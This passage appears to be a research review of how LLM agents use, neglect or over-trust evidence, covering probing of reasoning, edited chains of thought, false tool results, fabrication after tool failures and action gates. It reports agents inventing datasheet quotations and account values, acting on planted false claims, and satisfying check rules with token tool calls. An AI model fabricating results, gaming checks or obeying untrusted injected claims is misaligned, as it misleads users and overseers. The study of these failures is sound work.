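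From these beliefs and values, they calculated the expected regret of each move, which is how far it fell short of what an agent that knew the true state could expect. They split the regret into two parts. In the notation of the refund example, where V(*b*) is the expected value of the best single action under the belief *b*, an agent that chooses action *c* has

R = V(*b*) − Σ *b*(θ) · U(θ, *c*)

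I = Σ *b*(θ) · max over *a* of U(θ, *a*) − V(*b*).

R, the belief-action gap, is how much the agent loses by not choosing the best action given its own beliefs. I, the value of perfect state information, is how much the agent could still gain by learning the true state before choosing.

Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.8 to being in the first of two states. Action A is worth 10 in the first state and 0 in the second, and action B is the reverse.

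| | First state (0.8) | Second state (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Action B | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| The better action in each state | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the agent chooses B, R is 8 − 2 = 6 and I is 10 − 8 = 2, for a total regret of 8. Three quarters of that regret comes from acting against its own belief, which the agent could have avoided without more evidence.

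In the refund example with a 90% chance of a duplicate, an agent that refunds without looking has an R of 1 and an I of 9, so it mostly needs a lookup. An agent that reads "separate purchase" in a reliable record and refunds anyway has an R of 100 and an I of 0, so another lookup would not help it.

Okcu and colleagues compared the moves the model made after reasoning with those it made when they forced an immediate answer. The figures are averages over all decisions, in units of the inferred values.

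| | Immediate answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect state information, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the model's moves more consistent with its beliefs, even though those beliefs, as measured by the probes, became less precise. But less precise beliefs could produce this pattern by themselves. Suppose the agent in the two-state example still chooses B but now assigns the first state a probability of 0.6. R falls from 6 to 2, I rises from 2 to 4, and the total falls from 8 to 6. The measured values of R, I and the total moved in the same directions.

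The probes identified the model's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it. The model may have lost track of its position, or the probes may have become worse at decoding it. Okcu and colleagues also found the fall in R among the 2,465 decisions where every probe was right, but the decoded beliefs in those decisions were also vaguer after reasoning, so this check doesn't settle which explanation is correct.

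The inferred values also predict the model's choices only weakly. In positions left out of the fitting, they predicted 29.2% of the immediate moves and 45.2% of the moves made after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Okcu and colleagues fitted a separate set of values for each condition, so the two R figures may not be on quite the same scale.

A side experiment in a four-room grid gives clearer evidence that the model's activations held information that its moves did not reflect. From the same activations, the fitting method predicted the model's own moves 45.4% of the time and the best moves 96.0% of the time. Some of this gap is expected because the best moves follow a fixed rule and a language model's choices are partly random.

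The three moves into walls that the model had correctly reported may not show that it ignored what it knew, though they seem to be the plainest cases of this. Okcu and colleagues picked these cases because they were failures, and they asked about the wall in a separate query. That question may have led the model to check a square it had not considered when it moved, so they left such reports out of the calculation of R.

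### When the action settles

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning in 1,276 decisions, at up to 80 points per decision, and made it choose a move immediately. At the median, the preferred move stopped changing 49% of the way through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the reasoning explicitly stated the final choice, the preference had almost always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens. Someone reading the reasoning would therefore think the choice was open for longer than it was.

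It is clear only in hindsight when the model has settled on a move. The model changed its preferred move six times on average before settling, and even when it gave its eventual move a probability above 90%, it later switched away in 8.9% of cases. Correcting mistakes about its surroundings explains few of these changes. In a smaller set of decisions, Okcu and colleagues asked the model about nearby walls, the key and the door as it reasoned. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with a change in whether any of its answers was correct.

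Other studies find that the timing of a model's decision depends on the task. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes that predicted a model's answer before it wrote any reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read the final answer from the activations well before it appeared in the text, especially on easy recall questions, but they found more genuine reasoning on hard multi-step questions. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a model's decision about whether to intervene became easy to read only near the end of its reasoning.

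*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) calls settling early premature only when an agent settles before it gathers or uses evidence that would change its path. In the grid world, the model had the whole grid from the start, so there were no later observations for it to ignore when it settled halfway through its reasoning. A deployment agent would be at fault if it decided to ship before the test report arrived and kept to that decision after the report showed a failure.

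The decision to gather evidence can form early too. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe on a model's activations to predict whether it would call a tool, in some cases before it wrote any reasoning. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction reversed 7% to 79% of the decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model's reasoning often then justified the new decision. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also reports predicting and reversing tool calls in this way.

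A model may even judge correctly that it needs a tool and then not call it. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares how often this happens with how often a model calls a needed tool after judging it unnecessary. Failing to call the tool was more common by 42.58 percentage points in the version of Qwen3-235B that answers directly, and by 1.96 points in the version that reasons first. Reasoning evidently helped the model call tools it had correctly judged necessary, but this does not show whether it would have used the results.

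### Replacing an agent's reasoning

Okcu and colleagues gave the model the grid from one decision and part of the reasoning from another, which had led to a different move. The model then assigned an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that reasoning had led to, depending on how much of the reasoning they included, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made in that grid.

The researchers could often change the model's move by appending a single sentence, which claimed that a second look at the grid showed the model's second choice to be correct. The model switched in every case where it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. The grid remained in view throughout, so the model could have checked the claim it accepted.

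Edits to the activations had much less effect. Steering the model toward a chosen move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random shift of equal size. Copying in all the activations for the last 12 tokens of another decision's reasoning produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases. Okcu and colleagues tested only certain layers and kinds of edit, so they note that the model may still use the information stored in the activations. Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success with steering, but they were reversing a choice between two options, which is simpler than producing one particular move out of four.

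Reasoning also strongly influences what robots do. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) examined a model that reads an instruction, writes reasoning and then moves a robot. When the experimenters corrupted the instruction but supplied correct reasoning, the robot regained 47.8 percentage points of the success rate it had lost. When they left the instruction correct and corrupted the reasoning, the success rate fell by 20.8 points.

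In these experiments, someone else supplied the misleading text, but an agent's own earlier reasoning can also mislead it when that reasoning is out of date. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) studied this in *Computation, Not Memory*, using a small file system where agents had to archive unlocked log files and leave locked ones alone. From time to time, the agent received a message that a file's lock had changed, without the new setting. The agent had to work out the setting from the starting state and all the changes since, which always remained in its prompt.

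When Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. When it reasoned before each command, the share was between 1.4% and 2.3%. Giving the model an accurate table of the current locks, without reasoning, did not produce the same improvement, so missing information cannot have been the only problem. However, the table appeared after an empty reasoning block, where the model may not be used to finding such information.

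The experimenters then chose 75 points where the agent had earlier noted, correctly at the time, that a file was unlocked, and a new message announced that its lock had changed. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 cases. When the experimenters removed its notes and kept only the commands and observations, it moved the file in 10. The outdated note evidently influenced the model more than the new observation did. With fresh reasoning and the notes in place, the model moved the file in 21 cases, so reasoning made the error less frequent but often didn't prevent it.

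Mouseli and Moayedi also inserted reasoning written for a history that differed in the state of one lock, and the agent followed that reasoning even though its own history contradicted it. In such a case, the evidence is fairly clearly lost between the observations and the reasoning, because the action depends on the reasoning, which no longer matches the observations.

### When edited reasoning leaves the answer unchanged

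*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result. An agent based on GPT-4o answered questions on general knowledge, science and mathematics. Khanzadeh replaced the first step of its reasoning with a contradictory one and let the agent continue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then rated the similarity *S* of the original and new answers from 0 to 1, and the faithfulness score was 1 − *S*. A case counted as a violation if the answer stayed almost the same despite a substantial contradiction.

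| Subject | Average faithfulness | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

In one case, the agent had to start from a premise denying that humans cause climate change, but its answer was practically the same as before. Khanzadeh treats this as evidence that the reasoning is a rationalisation produced after the fact. He also reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its prior knowledge. In those cases, the later reasoning may have produced the correct answer by rejecting the false step. The score therefore penalises the agent for recovering from an error, as it would if the agent rejected a false tool result.

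This difference in procedure may explain much of the conflict with the grid-world results. Okcu and colleagues made the model move immediately after the inserted text, so it couldn't dispute the text first. Khanzadeh's agent could keep reasoning and could answer many of the questions from memory. The low violation rate in mathematics fits this explanation, because an agent usually can't recall the result of a new calculation.

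These numbers warrant caution because Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 queries but gives the overall violation rate, 76.7%, for 30 audited traces. The rates by subject cannot all come from those 30, since a rate that rounds to 96% requires at least 23 traces and one that rounds to 92% requires at least 12 more, for a total of 35. He also describes no tool calls, so the experiment tests whether answers depend on reasoning, not whether they depend on gathered evidence.

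*Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, tests something closer to that question. It holds the evidence fixed and varies the reasoning. In one condition the agent writes out particular steps, in another it only answers, and in a third the experimenters edit the steps. The study then measures whether the evidence supports the final answer. This can show whether writing out a step makes a supported answer more likely. But an agent can also give a supported answer from memory, so the experimenters would have to change the evidence as well to show that the answer depends on it.

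Any test that edits a model's reasoning may also change what it is meant to measure. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Schrödinger's CoT* that measuring the causal effect of a chain of thought alters that effect. A model may handle an inserted step differently from its own text, as with the handwritten sentences in the blackmail scenarios.

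## When agents follow tool results too readily

An agent can also trust its evidence too much. Suppose a fault in the billing database marks every charge as a duplicate. A refund agent that believes each record will pay every claim, even when the customer's bank statement shows two different purchases. Because its actions depend entirely on the record, it would do well in a test that only checks whether changing the record changes the action. Researchers have found agents that behave this way in financial advice, image recognition and software operations.

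### Financial advice from altered data

*Sell Me This Stock* (ICML 2026) tested agents built on eight language models, which recommended shares to clients over 23 turns of conversation. The agents looked up market data with tools and kept track of each client's preferences. The researchers ran every conversation twice, once with true data and once with altered data. With the altered data, the agents' recommendations did not match the client's stated appetite for risk in 65% to 99% of turns. In 80% of the cases where the agents cited a risk score, they repeated the altered value exactly.

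*AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version of the study with seven models. The researchers reversed the 1-to-5 risk scores, so that Tesla appeared as a 1 instead of a 5, and changed the volatility figures and headlines to match. A turn counted as mismatched if any recommended share was riskier than the client's stated tolerance allowed.

By that measure, the agents did badly with true data too. Between 46% and 78% of turns were mismatched, compared with 65% to 93% with altered data. Wu and colleagues attribute the high rate with true data partly to the choice of only ten shares. The altered data made the advice worse, but many of the mismatches would have occurred anyway.

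The agents' handling of warnings is stronger evidence of over-reliance. Claude Sonnet identified a problem in about 2% of turns but did not change its recommendations. The researchers also had agents compare the data with the model's prior knowledge of the shares. On one frontier model, this check flagged the altered data in 99% to 100% of turns, but the advice was no more suitable overall.

An operator would have had trouble noticing any of this from the usual quality score, which hardly changed. It gives a stock the same value for every client, so replacing the phone company Verizon with Amazon barely lowers the score, even if the client wants low risk.

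Wu and colleagues also moved risk scores by at most one point, which changed the agents' rankings 61% as much as the full alteration did. An agent can reasonably accept a score that is off by one, since little else would reveal the error. But a model that knows anything about Tesla has a reason to doubt the lowest possible risk score for the company.

### When it makes sense to defer

In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) had agents assign each research paper to one of 40 subjects. They gave the agents a graph neural network as a tool. This is a trained model that makes predictions from the links between items, in this case citations. An agent could query it for a paper's subject, a score meant to flag papers the network was likely to get wrong, and the probability of links to other papers.

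An agent using Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the network 97.6% to 99.2% of the time, depending on how often a paper's neighbours shared its subject. The agent's answers matched those the model gave without tools only 17% to 37% of the time. In 83% of cases, the agent made one call, read the predicted subject and never checked the warning score. The prompt told the agent to consult its tools, so making a call shows little, but nothing required the agent to adopt the result.

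Wang and Vemuri conclude that the agent exercised no judgement. The accuracy figures suggest that deferring was still a good policy.

| Share of neighbours with the same subject | Network alone | Agent with network | Agent without tools | Agent with neighbours' subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 30% | 29% | 16% | 13% |
| 30% to 70% | 44% | 44% | 20% | 40% |
| 70% or more | 71% | 71% | 42% | 81% |

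The network was much more accurate than the unaided agent in every row. In the last row, looking up the neighbours' subjects worked better than the network, but Wang and Vemuri gave that tool to a separate agent, so the agent that deferred to the network could not have used it.

To estimate how much accuracy is lost by deferring, Wang and Vemuri imagined a selector that picks a correct answer whenever any of the three agents has one. It would beat the deferring agent by 12 to 22 percentage points, but no real agent could do this because the selector has to know which answer is correct. When they built selectors that used only information available beforehand, such as the network's confidence, the best recovered at most about a third of the overall difference. Much of the apparent loss may therefore be unavoidable.

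Agreement with the network rose from 60% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 98% for one with 7 billion. Wang and Vemuri take this to mean that stronger models defer more. But the smallest model also lost accuracy when it disagreed with the network, so its disagreements may have been errors rather than signs of scepticism. All of these models are also far weaker than current frontier models.

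### Correct answers that agents abandoned

An agent is easier to fault when it already had the right answer and gave it up. *ToolGate* asked an agent for its current answer to a question about an image before and after each tool call. A vision model then judged whether the tool's output was right. In 309 of the sampled calls, the agent had the correct answer and the tool output was wrong. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%).

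This rate is rough, since two rounds of labelling disagreed on 35% of the calls. It may also be no higher than the rate for tool calls in general. Across all 15,782 calls, 9.9% turned a correct answer into a wrong one, but that total includes calls where the agent's answer was already wrong. If the agent started with the correct answer in 70% of calls, it abandoned about 14% of its correct answers, counting both calls where the tool was right and calls where it was wrong.

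A controlled experiment in the same study is more convincing. It used images that contained a particular object and inserted a text report from an imaginary detector. When the report confirmed the object, the model gave a 99% probability that it was visible. When the report falsely stated that the detector had found nothing, the probability fell to 14%. Telling the model to distrust tool results that contradicted the image raised the probability only to 46%.

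Even a correct tool result can lead an agent away from a correct answer. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* describes a multiple-choice question about the number of ways to choose 82 items from 85. The model gave a 99% probability to the right option, which stated that both 98,770 and the formula C(85, 3) were correct. It then ran a calculation that confirmed the two were equal, but switched to an option that gave only the number.

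### Claims the agent could have checked

*When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) introduces EnvTrustBench, a benchmark in which agents encounter false or outdated claims while doing ordinary software work. In one example, a user asks an agent to upload a payment report to a given address. The agent then reads a claim that the address is obsolete and that it should use another. The original address is still valid, which the agent can check, and the agent fails if it acts on the false claim.

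Agents failed in 3,206 of 3,850 runs (83.3%) across 55 cases and 14 combinations of model and harness. This rate doesn't estimate how often deployed agents fail. Sheng and colleagues describe the cases as stress tests, and they used the results of each round to design the next. Every run also contained a misleading claim, so the figures don't show how often the agents would have succeeded without one.

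The differences within the benchmark are more informative than the total. The table gives failure rates, each from 25 runs, for three of the 14 combinations on four of the 11 task types. The last row averages all 11 types.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | Qwen3.6-Plus in Codex | Qwen3.6-Plus in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to migrate a database | 0% | 92% | 92% |
| Decide whether to replace a secret key | 4% | 76% | 80% |
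| Choose a fix for a failed build | 92% | 16% | 84% |
| Choose how to connect a login library | 100% | 8% | 100% |
| All 11 types | 55.3% | 67.3% | 89.5% |

Claude never acted on the false claim in the database task but always acted on it in the login task. In the login task, Qwen nearly always resisted the false claim when it ran in Codex but never resisted it in OpenClaw. A model's readiness to believe what it reads can therefore vary with the task and the software it runs in. In a database run that Sheng and colleagues examined closely, Claude read a downloaded script, recognised that running it would overwrite the migration decision, and checked the current records first.

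### Who asserted the fact

An agent should give little weight to a statement, even a true one, if its source has no authority over the decision. An agent asked to send a contract to Alice should not change the recipient because of an outsider's note. Liao and colleagues, who compared trusted and untrusted labels, also measured how much such statements raised the error rate. They gave five open models a policy stating which sources could settle a decision, then added a statement that pointed to the wrong action.

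The models made errors in 6.7% of cases without the added statement, 9.5% when it was labelled untrusted and 12.2% when it was labelled trusted. Labelling the statement untrusted rather than trusted removed about half of the errors it added. This change corrected 4.0% of the decisions and made 1.2% wrong. The models evidently gave less weight to a source without authority, but they did not ignore it. The error rate for trusted statements is harder to judge, since an agent that follows a source it has been told to trust may be behaving correctly. The labels were also just words in the prompt, whereas real agents have to infer authority from where a message came from.

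An agent's final action can hide the influence of an untrusted statement. In one task, the user authorised two bags for a flight, and an old preference record listed four. Qwen3-4B chose two. When Liao and colleagues removed the user's authorisation, it chose four, and when they removed the old record as well, it went back to two. The old record affected the choice only when the user's authorisation was missing. This pattern appeared in 2.4% of their comparisons.

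### Invented market data

Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, tested whether evidence makes models more likely to answer a question that no evidence can settle. Twelve models had to decide what to tell a client who asked whether a price would be higher on a set date in the near future, which is close to a coin toss. The models could give a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable.

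In 40 cases, the models gave a probability 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question and 54.0% of the time when they also saw a panel of market indicators. The average distance of those probabilities from 50% rose only slightly, from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points.

Aggarwal then varied whether the panel's figures were true in 24 other cases. The models gave a probability 24.5% of the time with a short panel of true figures and 37.6% with a full one. When Aggarwal replaced every figure in the full panel with one from another date, the rate was 36.8%. The models had no way to spot the substitution, because the false figures were consistent with each other. But neither the true figures nor the false ones could predict the price, so neither should have made the models more willing to answer. The models answered only 3.5% of the time when the full panel belonged to a different asset, so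 they were checking whether the data concerned the right asset.

Giving a probability is a weak form of commitment, because even an answer of "52%" counted. If only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% count, the commitment rate with the full panel in the first 40 cases falls from 54.0% to 7.5%. Still, the models' answers were less accurate than always answering 50% would have been, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The models scored 0.281, while always answering 50% gives 0.25.

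The models also differed sharply, which the average does not show. Three Claude models together answered 1.4% of the time with the short panel and 40.3% with the full one, whether its figures were true or invented. Four other models never answered, three nearly always did, and the remaining two changed only a little.

### What a test has to measure

These results show that an agent can be highly sensitive to evidence and still use it badly. A good agent adjusts how strongly it responds according to how relevant and reliable the evidence is and whether its source has authority over the decision.

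Reliability alone can reverse the right action. Suppose again that nine disputed charges in ten are duplicates, a correct refund is worth 10 points and a mistaken one loses 5. The agent should then refund unless the chance that the charge is valid is above two thirds. The database record reads "separate purchase". If the database labels 99% of charges correctly, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the charge is valid as

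(0.1 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 92%,

and the agent should decline. If the database is right only 60% of the time, the chance is 14%, and the agent should refund despite the record. An experimenter who expected it to decline in both cases would mistake a sound decision for neglect.

A test therefore needs some edits that should change the agent's action and others that should not. The second group must include more than reworded records, because even a very credulous agent may ignore a change of wording. The table gives examples for a refund agent that would normally see a reliable, up-to-date record marking charge C2 as a duplicate.

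| Edit | What it tests | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| The current record for C2 reads "separate purchase" | Use of good evidence | Decline |
| A record for another customer's charge reads "separate purchase" | Relevance | Refund |
| An outdated copy of the C2 record reads "separate purchase" | Reliability | Refund |
| An email from a stranger asserts that C2 was a separate purchase | Authority | Refund |

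One way to score the test is to subtract one rate of change from the other:

*D* = P(action changes | edit should change it) − P(action changes | edit should not).

*D* is 0 both for an agent that ignores everything (0 − 0) and for one that believes everything (1 − 1). If an agent stops refunding in 18 of 20 runs when the current record changes, and in 16 of 20 when a stranger makes the same claim, *D* is only 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. Aggarwal adds questions that the market panel could answer in order to calculate a similar difference, Youden's J. The models answered almost all of those questions correctly, so the panel had not simply confused them.

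### Why agents copy some results and pass over others

The same model can neglect evidence in one task and follow it too readily in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely changed its treatment plan when Turk added or removed an operation in a cancer patient's chart. As a financial adviser, it gave mismatched recommendations in 93% of turns with altered data, the highest rate among the seven models Wu and colleagues tested.

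An agent that acts on the first plausible result both trusts that result too much and fails to use evidence that would have contradicted it. EnvTrustBench defines failure this way, and most of the SSCBench agents that relied on a false success message had the same fault. But this overlap does not explain why a coding agent dismisses a failing test that it has just run and read.

Another possibility is that models resist evidence that conflicts with a strong belief. This would fit both the agents that recovered from false facts about well-known subjects and the subject-labelling agent, which had little knowledge that could conflict with the evidence. In tests, however, strong beliefs gave only partial protection. In *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, a model that was at least 80% confident in the correct answer before using tools still ended on a wrong one in 15.9% of cases.

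Some of that is expected, since confidence that starts near 100% has little room to rise and a lot of room to fall. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the changes in confidence among questions. In the actual data, 16.3% of these confident answers fell below a probability of one half, compared with 5.5% in the shuffled data, or 10.3% when the researchers shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty.

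The same study shows that how evidence is presented also matters. It took misleading clues from cases where tools had already done harm and showed each clue to three models in several ways. On average, the models abandoned their correct answers 49.8% of the time when the clue appeared as a tool result, and 19.1% of the time when the prompt also limited how much authority to give it. Selecting cases where tools had done harm makes both rates high, but the clue was identical in both conditions, so its content can't explain the difference.

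Models and tasks also clearly differ, but that does little to explain the conflict. Even the differences between models change from one set of cases to another. In Aggarwal's cases with a market panel, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a probability in 45.8% of one set and none of another, while Claude Opus 4.8 gave one in 12.5% of the first set and 86.1% of the second.

The remaining explanation, which is a conjecture, is that agents more readily follow results that let them carry on with what they are doing. An agent can copy a risk score or a subject label into the answer it is already preparing, but a failing test requires it to stop or make a new plan. Agents may also be readier to use a result they requested than something they came across, which would fit how rarely they opened planted solutions. However, the models in Tafveez's study usually halted when a safety report gave them reason to, and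 contradictory records made agents in SafeActBench much less likely to act.

None of these experiments presented equally reliable facts in both roles. An experimenter could do this with two separate edits to the same billing record: changing the amount due from $49.99 to $39.99, and changing the status to "already refunded". If agents regularly copied the new amount but paid the refund a second time, that would support the conjecture. If they responded equally well to both edits, the earlier results would need another explanation.

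## Remedies that have been tested

### Checking that the agent called its tools

The simplest remedy for an agent that skips its evidence is a rule that checks whether the log contains the required tool call. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, tested two such rules on agents that extract values from the datasheets of electronic components, such as the pressure range of a barometer. They had found a Qwen model that gave correct values without opening a datasheet. Their harness required answers in a fixed format, and the software running the model enforced that format from the first token, so the model could not write a tool call. It gave an answer in that format anyway and invented a quotation from the datasheet. These runs counted as successes until someone read a log, because the usual score only compares the value with the datasheet.

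One rule flags a run with a correct value if the agent made no call to navigate the datasheet. The other flags it if the agent navigated the datasheet but never searched the text or extracted a table, as it might to double-check a value. Ye and Lin withheld the relevant tools from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50 runs and supplied the correct value themselves. All 50 were flagged, which was guaranteed because the experimenters had removed the calls the rules check for. The rules flagged none of 207 ordinary successful runs by three models, but those runs cover only 25 questions, so the rate of false alarms per question could be as high as 11%.

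Neither rule can flag a run in which an agent uses its tools on the wrong document, because the log still contains all the required calls. In another 100 runs, the tools appeared to work but returned either nothing or pages from a different component's datasheet. Claude and GPT-5.1 gave no answer in 92 of these runs and a wrong answer in eight. Six of the eight wrong answers matched the wrong datasheet. For example, when asked for the operating temperature of a light sensor, Claude copied a row about a motor driver.

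Searching the correct datasheet for the agent's quotation works better. It flagged all 11 runs in which an agent had quoted something after receiving the wrong datasheet. But an exact search would also flag an honest paraphrase of the right page, and it can't detect an agent that quotes the right passage and then ignores it.

A rule about the presence of a call also becomes less informative once agents have a reason to satisfy it. A single search is enough to satisfy the second rule. In the ordinary runs, agents averaged five searches or table extractions, but nothing rewarded them for meeting the rule. If a harness rejected every answer without a search, or a developer trained a model on the rule, the easiest way to comply would be to run one search whose result doesn't affect the answer. The developer who ordered an agent to keep rereading a rules file got this kind of compliance when the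 agent read ten lines at a time. Ye and Lin recommend using such signals to flag suspicious runs for human review, not to approve releases automatically. The rules work well for detecting a broken harness, like the one that blocked Qwen's tool calls, and they will remain useful for this longer if developers keep them out of the agent's instructions and training.

### Making tool failures explicit

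Other remedies change how a result is presented to the model. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values held in fictional company systems, such as a bank account balance. The model had to call a tool, which always returned an unusable result. They counted a response as dishonest if it presented a value without a warning or gave a false reason for refusing, such as having no access to balances.

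The rate of dishonest responses was 10.2% with a neutral prompt and 14.1% with a prompt that told the model to base its answer on the tool's value. It was 24.7% with CrewAI's standard prompt (CrewAI is a framework for building agents), though that figure comes from a slightly different procedure. The table breaks down the 14.1% rate by what the tool returned, with 86 questions for each type of failure.

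| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| "OK" status, value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |
| "OK" status, corrupted value | 23.3% |
| "OK" status, outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| "OK" status, required field missing | 14.0% |
| "OK" status, empty result | 8.1% |
| "OK" status, result cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Error status, server error | 0% |
| Error status, timeout | 0% |

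The highest figures may overstate the harm because repeating unusable text counts as fabrication. "The current balance is [REDACTED]" scores the same as an invented balance of $4,182.30, although any customer would see that the first gives no balance. The fairest comparison is between empty results and errors, because neither contains a value to repeat. The fabrication rate fell from 8.1% with empty results to zero with errors. This suggests that a harness should turn unusable results into explicit errors before they reach the model. Sethi and colleagues propose this but did not test it.

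They tested an addition to the prompt that required the model to begin its answer with a status line reading either OK or FAILED, and to choose FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. This reduced dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.9% (from 97 of the 688 questions to 6). An instruction to verify the result, without a label for failure, reduced them only to 6.5%. In SafeActBench, by contrast, a general warning about missing evidence had no clear effect, and supplying the tool responses in advance clearly helped only one model.

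Sethi and colleagues conclude that the status line works because it names something the model may do instead of answering. That is plausible, but other features of the addition could also account for part of the improvement. Although they call it a single sentence, it runs to several lines and lists what counts as a failure, including empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text, which are much the same failures as in the benchmark. It also requires the model to classify the result before writing anything else.

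The effect was smaller in prompts the researchers didn't write. Dishonest responses fell from 28.3% to 6.1% with CrewAI's prompt, from 13.4% to 3.6% with LlamaIndex's, and from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents'. These are two- to fivefold reductions, compared with a sixteenfold reduction for the researchers' own prompt.

Every result in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. The experiment doesn't show how often the status line makes a model reject good results, and even a low rate could matter. If tools fail in 2% of calls, the status line would prevent a dishonest answer in about 0.26% of all calls. If it also made the model reject 1% of good results, it would cause a needless refusal in 0.98% of all calls, nearly four for each dishonest answer it prevented. An operator might accept that ratio when the tool reports bank balances but not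 when it reports stock levels.

### Passing evidence from one agent to another

Operators often divide a task among several agents, and the agent that makes the decision may see only a summary of what the others found. *Governance at the Boundary* (Li and Wang, 2026) measured what such summaries leave out. The agents handled simulated bank customers, some of whom had names similar to entries on a sanctions list. The same model worked as a single agent, as a chain of three agents, or as a coordinator that delegated work to others. The table shows how often the summaries dropped a decisive fact that an agent had found, in cases where the fact had to pass through two handoffs.

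| Model | Single agent | Chain of three | Coordinator and helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 22 of 26 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 | 1 of 18 |

Single agents always score zero because they have no handoff where facts could be lost. The other columns depend heavily on the model. Qwen lost most of the facts, even though it was told that the next agent would receive only the summary, while gpt-4.1-mini lost almost none. Li and Wang did not test frontier models, which may write even better summaries.

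A lost fact could cause an error in either direction. In one type of case, an agent discovered that a company had a hidden owner, but the summary omitted this and the bank failed to investigate the owner. In another, a customer shared a politician's name but had a different date of birth and nationality. When the summary omitted those differences, the deciding agent escalated a harmless case. Neither decision was perfunctory, because the deciding agent had never seen the missing fact.

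Dividing the work helped Qwen find evidence. The coordinator and its helpers found a decisive fact in 27 of 100 runs, compared with 16 for the single agent. But they lost that fact before the decision in 22 of the 27 runs, so fewer facts reached the decision than with the single agent.

Keeping everything in one agent's context prevents this loss, but in this experiment it barely improved the final outcome. Only 8 of 596 runs handled the case correctly in every respect, and single agents failed nearly as often as groups. The measure may also overstate the loss, because it searches the summary for set strings and could miss a fact conveyed in other words.

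Li and Wang suggest structured handoffs, with rules about what a summary must contain, but did not test them. A form with a field for each required fact would show when a fact was missing, but only if the designer had foreseen the need for it. The deciding agent could instead have access to the original results, but it might not open them, just as GPT-5.4 often skipped a simulation report that it had to retrieve.

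### Tying actions to recorded results

A gate is software that checks an action before it takes effect and can block it. In the refund example, the agent proposes to refund $49.99 for charge C2. The gate looks up what the billing tool returned for C2 in this session and compares the charge, the amount and the status with the proposed refund. If the record reads "separate purchase", or the agent never fetched it, the gate blocks the refund.

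With the payoffs used earlier, a gate with a reliable record raises the value of an agent that looks and refunds regardless from −1 to 9, the same as that of an agent that reads the record carefully. The gate doesn't make the agent use its evidence, but in this one decision, neglecting the evidence no longer lowers the payoff. An agent that looks and then declines every request is still worth 0, because the gate can only block wrong refunds and can't issue the ones the agent should have made.

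Comparing arguments with recorded values would also catch some transcription errors. For example, it would have caught the SafeActBench agent's error of reading one bibliography identifier and submitting another, unless the wrong identifier had also appeared in a tool result.

A gate can also check the result of an action before it allows the next step. This would help with the false success messages in SSCBench. More than half of the agents that relied on such a message never saw that the flight reservation was unchanged, and a harness that automatically reread the reservation would have shown them. The rest had seen it and relied on the message anyway, so the harness would also have to block their next step.

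The evidence for gates is mostly indirect. Rabinovich and colleagues ran ToolGuard's checks only on finished trajectories, so their near-miss counts don't show what blocking would have achieved. Mahale cites several recent systems that check whether a proposed action should run, including AttriGuard and CausalArmor, which defend against malicious instructions hidden in tool results. He treats them as separate from his own subject, because a disputed decision still needs explaining even if a gate blocked nothing.

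Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a gate for software releases. They work at JFrog, which sells tools for storing and distributing software, and they do not report having put the design into operation. The harness would save a log of each coding session where the agent could not access it. When someone commits the code, the system would sign a record linking the commit to those logs, and the gate would refuse to deploy any commit whose record was missing or altered.

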